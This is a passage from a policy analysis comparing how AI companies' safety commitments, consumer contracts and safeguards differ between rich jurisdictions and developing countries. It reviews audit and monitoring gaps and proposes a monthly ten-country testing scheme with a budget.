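The Seoul commitments covered models regardless of where their users lived, but they gave companies' home governments a role that other governments lacked. Companies were to set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their "home governments" where appropriate, and to share more detailed information with those parties. The American government might therefore advise OpenAI on which risks were intolerable, while Malawi's government had no such role, although its citizens could use the same model.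 If a risk mattered mainly in Malawi, the parties consulted would have had little reason to raise it.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi paid more attention to users outside AI companies' home countries. Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures, particularly for the Global South. The testing commitment addresses the lack of tests in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But a company could test its chatbot in Khmer, find that it often fails, and release it in Cambodia anyway without breaking the commitment. Preventing this would require a further promise to fix the failures or delay the release.

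### The European code and California's law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, covers models that companies supply in the EU. Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is mandatory. According to the European Commission (2025), developers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the Act. Signatories must base their decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, sets out this requirement alongside the companies' own policies.

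OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced that the company intended to sign the code. Anthropic announced the same intention. Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. CIO Dive notes that the code cannot control how American companies run their models, but they must meet European requirements to operate in Europe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, which makes a company's own promises legal duties. Anthropic supported the law and wrote a separate framework to comply with it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary, so Anthropic can change that policy without changing what California can enforce.

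OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, divides these duties by place. The American company OpenAI OpCo is responsible for following SB 53 "for covered models in the United States". OpenAI Ireland is responsible for the European code, and its board oversees the risks "for EU purposes". People in Kenya may benefit from the same tests, but the framework gives neither subsidiary a legal responsibility to them.

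In the framework, OpenAI promises to update a model's published report if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. This promise applies only to models "subject to the EU AI Act". If such a model is sold worldwide, everyone can read the update, but the promise would not cover a model released only outside Europe.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not open it to the EU until July. A promise tied to European law would not have protected Bard's first users during those two months. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models did not let people or companies based in the EU use the models directly, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them.

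SB 53 could protect people outside California because its definition of a catastrophe does not depend on where the harm occurs. OpenAI's version of the definition covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The financial threshold affects countries less equally. In a country that produces $5 billion of goods and services a year, an AI-assisted attack on the banks could cause $500 million in damage, a tenth of annual output, and still not count unless it also killed more than 50 people. It would count if the threshold were based on a share of national output.

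Disclosure rules benefit people in other countries more easily than other protections do. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data because the AI Act requires them, and a journalist in Nairobi can read them as easily as one in Brussels. But the journalist in Nairobi has no right under EU law to complain if a summary is wrong.

The main texts compare as follows.

| Document | Scope | Geographic wording | Consequence of breach |
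|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Catastrophic risks from its models | "All publicly deployed models" | Internal investigation; possible public notice |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm from highly capable models | No country limit apparent | No legal penalty of its own |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Severe misuse and loss of control | "A global public good" | No legal penalty of its own |
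| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Chemical, biological and cyber risks; loss of control | "Global" response to incidents | Internal reporting and review |
| xAI's 2025 framework | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | No country limit apparent | No legal penalty of its own |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks from advanced models | Advice from "home governments" | Bad publicity |
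| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Usage findings; tests in more languages | Particular attention to the Global South | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice | Advanced models supplied in the EU | The EU market | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from advanced models | Harm counts wherever it occurs | Fines from California |

The maximum fines under the two laws differ greatly. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to Enterprise DNA. The AI Act allows up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million in Europe, which is equal to the maximum fine for 600 violations in California.

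Google's voluntary framework has no comparable penalty. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This weakness matters most to users whose governments have no other way to hold Google to account.

### Consumer terms in Europe and elsewhere

OpenAI offers the same chatbot under one contract for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and another for most other countries. The versions in force in 2025 differed on most of the terms that matter when something goes wrong.

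| Subject | European terms | Terms for most other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 14 days to change one's mind in the EEA and UK | Payments non-refundable unless local law requires a refund |
| Liability | OpenAI answers for foreseeable losses it causes | Limit of $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is higher |
| Disputes | The user's local courts | Private arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
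| Data | European rights and a regulator to complain to | Rights depend on local law |

Suppose a fault in ChatGPT causes two subscribers, one in Munich and one in Mumbai, foreseeable losses of $2,000 each. The subscriber in Munich could sue at home for the full amount. The one in Mumbai, who pays $4.50 a month, would have paid $54 in a year, so the contract would limit the claim to $100. Both would still have to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

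An Indian court might not enforce the $100 limit, and OpenAI's general terms state that some countries don't allow such clauses. The contract can still discourage people from claiming, because someone who reads that they have agreed to arbitration and the limit may not know that local law gives them more protection.

OpenAI's use of two sets of terms is fairly strong evidence of regulatory arbitrage. The company had already written the better contract and could have extended it without any engineering, but doing so would have exposed it to more claims, so it had a reason to keep both versions. Under-investment is a poor explanation because Americans also got the weaker terms, even though the United States is OpenAI's largest market and shares its language, and because the differences in terms match countries' laws more closely than their incomes.

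Some differences may be legitimate, because a contract has to name courts and laws that exist where the customer lives. But nothing in Indian or American law prevents a company from offering 14 days to withdraw, or from accepting liability for losses it could have foreseen.

### Exceptions in both directions

Some consumer protections are the same everywhere. ChatGPT users around the world can stop their conversations from being used for training, and Anthropic introduced a similar choice for its consumer users in 2025. These companies gave Australians a choice that Meta had denied them. Europeans still have an advantage because they can complain to a regulator if a company ignores their choice.

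OpenAI's usage rules from October 2025 also applied several European bans worldwide. They prohibited customers from using its models for social scoring, or to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans closely resemble parts of the AI Act. Applying them worldwide is a small example of the Brussels Effect, and it probably cost OpenAI little revenue. A worker in Sudland whose employer breaks the rule on emotions still has no legal claim under it.

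The promises about teenagers also depend less on location than the hypothesis predicts. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), OpenAI calls for a global standard and accepts that companies should build in "appropriate safeguards by default". Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports plans to give under-18s less practical information about weapons, and adds that some limits apply "regardless of a user's age". Such limits could help most where nobody checks ages, because teenagers cannot avoid them by lying about their age.

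Safeguards against serious misuse can vary by country too. In September 2025, citing security risks, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by businesses from countries it doesn't serve, including China, wherever those companies operated. This was the opposite of arbitrage because it tightened access based on ownership instead of reducing the cost of providing it.

Companies also make exceptions for particular users. Anthropic lets some trusted users work without its usual filters, which may help researchers who study diseases or defend computer networks. The policy does not favour rich countries, but a well-known laboratory in Boston may find it easier to prove that it is trustworthy than a small one in Dakar, which would then face more restrictions.

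The hypothesis is therefore mostly right about catastrophic misuse and only partly right about consumers. Contracts, legal data rights and health functions vary by country, but settings that cost a company little, and safeguards it fears being sued over at home, are often the same across countries.

### Equal rules and equal results

A company can promise equal rules, meaning the same safeguard for every user, or equal results, meaning every user ends up equally well protected. Most of the frameworks come close to equal rules. The UN principles of December 2025 are closer to equal results because they call for equivalent levels of safety in every country.

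Suppose Marlow runs one filter worldwide, and it stops 99% of harmful requests in English but only 90% in Hausa. Marlow has kept a promise to apply the same rules everywhere, yet harmful requests get through ten times as often in Hausa. To give Hausa speakers the same result, Marlow would have to cut the filter's failure rate in Hausa from 10% to 1%.

Marlow could keep a promise of strictly equal results by making the English filter worse. A minimum standard avoids this, such as no more than 10 failures per 1,000 in any language in which Marlow advertises the chatbot. The promise would also need a limit on wrongful refusals, since Marlow could otherwise meet the standard by refusing almost everything in Hausa.

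A company has its own reasons to prevent catastrophic misuse in every language. An English speaker who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into Hausa, so a weak Hausa filter endangers people in London as well. Bad advice to a Hausa speaker who is considering suicide doesn't create the same risk elsewhere. Companies are therefore likely to fix the weapons filter sooner than the suicide advice, unless someone requires otherwise.

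A chatbot that failed equally often in every language would still be more dangerous for users with no clinic nearby to correct its mistakes. Developers can promise to study how people use their products in such places, and to change the products if users are coming to harm, though they cannot promise equal health outcomes. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and incident reports, which could help if they recorded the user's language and country.

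### Stricter promises for more vulnerable users

Nestlé and Danone restrict some formula advertising more tightly in countries with high child mortality or malnutrition. None of the five AI frameworks appears to have a similar rule for poorer countries. Anthropic does apply a related principle to security when it recommends protecting models against the strongest likely attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Under that principle, weaker regulation calls for stronger protection. Applied to customers, it would mean taking extra care in countries where the authorities are least able to protect them.

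A rule requiring extra care should call for more preparation before release, not simply more refusals. If Marlow's chatbot refused all medical questions in countries with few doctors, it would deny information to the people with the fewest alternatives. Marlow could instead have local clinicians test the health answers, check that the emergency numbers work, and review a sample of conversations in the first months, with users' consent. If these measures cost too much, Marlow might not launch in the country.

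The company would also have to decide whether to apply the stricter rule to whole countries or to vulnerable individuals. A country-wide rule would be simple, but it would treat a surgeon in Nairobi as more vulnerable than a lonely teenager in Zurich. Judging individuals could be more accurate, but the company would have to collect data about people's age, health or income, and privacy laws are often weakest in the countries where this might help most.

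Language may be a better basis than either, because it is already evident from the conversation. A company could promise that until its chatbot met a minimum standard in a language, it would monitor conversations in that language more closely and warn users that its safeguards were less reliable. Hausa speakers in both London and Kano would get this extra protection, but English speakers in Kano would not, so the company would still need separate precautions for places with few clinics. Such a promise would also be worth little if nobody outside the company could verify it.

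## Who checks AI products outside the strictest jurisdictions

Someone outside the company has to test a chatbot in both Lisbon and Maputo to find out whether it protects people equally well in the two cities. Few governments could do this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 researchers, reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Most therefore depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

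### What governments have put in place

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of national rules. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions filled in questionnaires about laws, policies and government action between November 2023 and September 2025, and a separate team reviewed their evidence. The index gives each country a score out of 100 based on 38 indicators. AI policy counts for 60% of the score, civil society for 10%, and wider conditions such as the rule of law and consumer protection for 30%. Countries lose points if there is credible evidence that their government has used AI in ways that seriously threaten people's rights.

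The average score was about 35. Developed countries, which the index calls the Global North, averaged 55, and developing countries, the Global South, averaged 27.

AI policies have spread quickly in developing countries. The index covers 17 policy topics, including children's rights, safety and redress. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the average number of topics with a policy rose by 83% in the South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and by 35% in the North, from 8.2 to 11.1. Although the South's average grew faster in percentage terms, the gap between the two averages widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

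About 78% of the South's policies are also non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 gains in enforceability between the two editions, 67 in the North and nine in the South.

The EU's AI Act explains much of that contrast. It accounts for 51 of the 67 northern gains, because the index credits it separately to each EU country and topic. Without it, the count is 16 in the North and nine in the South. The South is still far behind per country, since the index covers 98 southern countries and only 37 northern ones. The count also measures laws as written, including provisions not yet in force. The AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots, for example, took effect almost a year after the researchers stopped collecting data.

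Some of the newer laws in the Global South could help consumers. Peru prohibits manipulative and deceptive uses of AI and specifically protects children. Ethiopia's data law lets people contest fully automated decisions, and Kyrgyzstan lets them appeal to a regulator or a court.

Such rights depend on an agency that can enforce them. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 55% of policies worldwide and 45% in the Global South. Implementation most often took the form of training courses and workshops, found in 70 countries, while only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies. Only 47 countries had a policy on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, and few required developers to adapt their systems to local conditions. A company that releases a chatbot whose safeguards are weak in Khmer is therefore unlikely to be breaking any AI rule.

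The index rates governments and not companies, so a high score does not show that people in a country get safer products.

### Money, skill and access

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked for independent audits of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. They found fewer than 20 published in ten years, and none from sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. Britain has 524 companies that sell services for checking AI.

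Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for Eticas, which audits AI systems, argue that the shortage is mainly one of funding. They say that auditors develop skills when someone pays for audits, and that no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent audit as a condition of funding.

Small teams can find serious faults in AI systems. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The system had a headline accuracy of 0.94 out of 1, but it predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from their family, not whether the child would be harmed. At the threshold it used for alerts, it missed about one in four of the children who were separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of its training data.

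Eticas also audited a Brazilian hospital tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and found that it underestimated the risk to women aged 18 to 39. Thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region found problems in every system, though many of the problems were cheap to fix. For instance, a Ugandan project that estimates coffee yields needed to anonymise farmers' records before releasing any data.

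Eticas delivered the child-welfare audit report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone followed its recommendations.

Auditors also need access to the systems they check. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. In Buenos Aires, experts could examine the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives only after a lawsuit and a court order. They found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

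Skill seems to matter more than one would expect from the funding argument. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the low cost of their audits partly to what they learned from several hundred earlier ones, and a new team in Dakar would not have that experience. They also describe state capacity as the "binding constraint" in the South. For example, a landslide warning can't save anyone if officials can't get it to the village.

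*Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) reports what 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa said held them back. They lacked trained staff, computing power and tests in local languages, and access to a company's model could cost thousands of dollars. Money could eventually solve most of these problems, but it would do less to ease the fear of a diplomatic backlash, which Dias also lists as an obstacle.

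Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, so it would benefit if funders required them. Its proposal is still sensible, because a funder can add a condition to a grant much faster than a parliament can pass a law. The cases suggest the condition should guarantee access and publication as well as payment.

Most of these audits covered systems governments used, not products people chose. Three academic studies in India come closer to consumer protection. Researchers tested commercial face and speech recognition services through the interfaces the companies sell to developers, and accuracy fell sharply for Indian faces and voices. Local researchers could test chatbots in much the same way without waiting for a government to release records.

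### International bodies

Several international bodies collect information about AI products, but none of them can order a company to change one.

| Mechanism | Who takes part | What information it provides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reports | 35 organisations in 2026 | Companies' descriptions of their own practices | Publication |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten members | Testing methods and some joint results | Advice to testers |
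| UN scientific panel | 40 researchers | Reviews of published research | Better-informed governments |
| UN global dialogue | 163 countries in 2026 | Statements by governments and others | Possible agreement |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who reports an incident | Publicly reported harms | Publicity |
| UN consumer guidelines | UN members | National laws and agencies | Recommendations to governments |

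The Hiroshima reports come most directly from the companies. They follow a voluntary code that the G7 group of rich democracies launched in 2023. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the code's 11 actions into questions on topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and produced 25 reports in its first round.

The OECD (2026) released a simpler version in May, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports from 2026. The contributors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, a Korean preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro. Infosys of India was the only contributor from a developing country. Meta and xAI do not appear to have reported in either round.

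The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. A company could accurately report that it tests its chatbot in 40 languages without mentioning that the chatbot fails in one of them. The Code for infant formula also asks companies to monitor themselves, but outside monitors have found many breaches.

The network of national AI institutes has more technical skill but a narrow membership. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as members. Kenya is the only African member, and no country in Latin America or South Asia belongs. The network dropped "safety" from its name to concentrate on the science of measurement, according to a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on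 AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside testers on how to choose tests and make results comparable. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the network's members were set up to study dangers from the most advanced models and do not monitor products in use. Their criticism is mostly fair, although the network's joint language test did include privacy and ordinary crime. Singapore's institute has also written about testing a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, which is closer to what consumers use.

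In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies agreed on 9 November to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. The declaration focuses on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. The repository could also hold tests of age checks or health advice, but nobody has promised to include them.

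A stronger proposal came in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body could help poorer countries if it tested consumer products in their languages, but so far it is only an idea.

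The UN's bodies include far more countries. Eight of the scientific panel's 40 members come from African countries. The panel's mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and it does not test products. The first global dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where views were converging, which do not include monitoring companies: AI's promise and wider effects, unequal capacity, human rights and international cooperation. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

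Incident databases could reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Adams and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 46% more incidents in 2025 than the year before. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. A database also misses incidents that people don't report, and Adams and colleagues warn that complaint channels are often hard to reach. If a chatbot in Laos gives dangerous advice in Lao and no journalist hears about it, the incident is unlikely to appear, so a low count for a poor country is not good evidence that AI causes little harm there.

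The UN guidelines on consumer protection cover the right subjects, but UNCTAD's counts of laws and agencies do not show whether a particular chatbot is safe. The principles that the General Assembly approved in December 2025 are more useful to a tester because under them companies should provide equivalent safety in every country, though others have to check whether companies do.

It is unclear whether any of these mechanisms has changed an AI product in a poorer country. Most are less than three years old, and a company might fix a fault after a joint test without announcing it. The clearest changes came from national authorities. For example, Brazil made Meta simplify its objection form, and Indonesia obtained promises from X by blocking Grok.

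### What AI lacks that formula and medicines had

National authorities with real powers also had the best record on infant formula and tobacco. But most developing countries have neither binding rules for AI nor the staff to enforce them, so they have to rely more on other arrangements.

AI has no shared monitoring protocol like NetCode. The institutes' new guidance could become part of one, but it covers how to evaluate models, not how to compare the versions a company offers in Portugal and Mozambique.

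AI products also need independent buyers to compare them across countries, like those who exposed the sugar in Nestlé's baby cereal, because a teenager in Mozambique can't see that a teenager in Portugal gets a stricter filter. Tests through developer interfaces would not reveal this difference.

Formula companies also face published scores, which probably encouraged some of them to broaden their policies. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, but not on how their treatment of customers differs between countries.

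Home-country rules made American drug exporters supply fuller warnings in Nigeria. No close equivalent exists for AI. The EU's AI Act mainly protects people in the EU, and California's law is limited to catastrophic risks. The EU could require European companies to offer Mozambicans the same safeguards, but that would not cover most popular chatbots, which come from American companies.

Importing countries could act for themselves. The WHO's certificates for medicines would be easier to adapt to chatbots than the Rotterdam Convention's controls on shipments. Before a chatbot launches, Mozambique could ask the company to list the safeguards it provides in Portugal and explain any it plans to leave out. The company might ignore a small country's request, so several countries would do better to ask together.

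### A monthly check in ten countries

Researchers could fill part of this gap with a check modelled on NetCode. They would test the same products in ten countries each month, using the same kinds of account, requests and settings, and publish the differences.

The comparison should group countries that share a language, so that the effects of law aren't confused with the effects of language. One possible set is Portugal, Brazil and Mozambique for Portuguese; France and Senegal for French; and Ireland, the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for English.

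In each country, a local tester would buy an ordinary phone and SIM card and register adult accounts and one teenage account with each of five popular chatbots. The tester would record whether the chatbot asked for proof of age, whether users could opt out of having their conversations used for training, which contract applied, and whether the crisis line number worked. These are mostly yes-or-no questions, so one month could be enough to find a missing safeguard.

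The testers would also send each chatbot 100 requests on the same day. Some would be harmful, others would be harmless but sound harmful, and the rest would ask for advice about health, money or a personal crisis. Graders would not know which country an answer came from. The testers would send another 100 requests in Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Hindi to check whether people in Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and India got worse protection in those languages than in English or French.

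One month's answers would not be enough to detect small differences. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in Lisbon and 10% in Maputo. With 100 requests in each city, the margin of error on that five-point difference is about seven points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Six months of results, with new requests each month, would reduce the margin to about three points, making the difference fairly convincing.

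Rough assumptions about pay and working time give the following budget.

| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Ten part-time local testers | $10,000 |
| Two graders for each of 7,000 answers | $7,000 |
| Writing and translating new requests | $5,000 |
| Phones, subscriptions and data storage | $3,000 |
| Central staff, including a lawyer | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$45,000** |

The grading figure is based on an assumed two minutes per answer at $15 an hour. The whole check would cost about $540,000 a year, roughly a thousandth of the $350 million to $600 million that Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate as yearly funding for AI in development.

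Replacing the human graders with an AI model would save little and could ruin the results, given the errors AI graders made in the institutes' joint language test. Writing good local requests also takes longer than a translation budget allows for. Dias describes how Indian researchers adapting an American test of social bias had to rewrite questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures before testing.

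### Objections to the check

A company could recognise the test accounts and treat them better. Testers could make this harder by using ordinary phones, changing accounts regularly and keeping new requests secret until after each round, but this secrecy would prevent outsiders from fully checking the test. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that testers state their aims and methods clearly but withhold details that would help people misuse a model or let companies prepare for the test. Testers could also let an independent reviewer see everything.

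An adult researcher who registers as a 15-year-old to test a product probably breaks the company's terms, and the company could close the account or sue. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", so researchers could ask them for written permission to run such accounts. But a company that knows about the test may prepare for it, so a law protecting good-faith testers would be better.

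Some differences would also have harmless explanations. Companies often release a feature to a random group of users first, so one account in Nairobi might lack a safeguard that another account there has. The researchers would need several accounts in each country and should give companies time to explain a difference before publishing it, as the Office of Technology Assessment did with the drug labels it studied. Even then, the check would detect a double standard more reliably than it would identify the reason for it.

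Publishing only the differences between countries could reward a company for removing a safeguard in Lisbon or refusing almost every request in Maputo. The published results should include each country's rates of unsafe answers and wrongful refusals. They should also cover companion apps that carry the same brand.

Testing in ten countries would still leave out most of the world, including the places where companies expect the least scrutiny. The researchers could replace two of the ten every six months without announcing which countries would come next. Products in Chad or Laos might then be tested only occasionally, but companies could no longer assume that nobody would check them.

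Publicity may not be enough where a safeguard costs a company a lot of revenue, as the doctors who wrote to drug companies found in Australia. Regulators could make better use of the results. An official in Maputo with no laboratory could use them to show a company that its chatbot asks for proof of age in Lisbon, and order the company to add the same check in Mozambique if the law there allows such an order.
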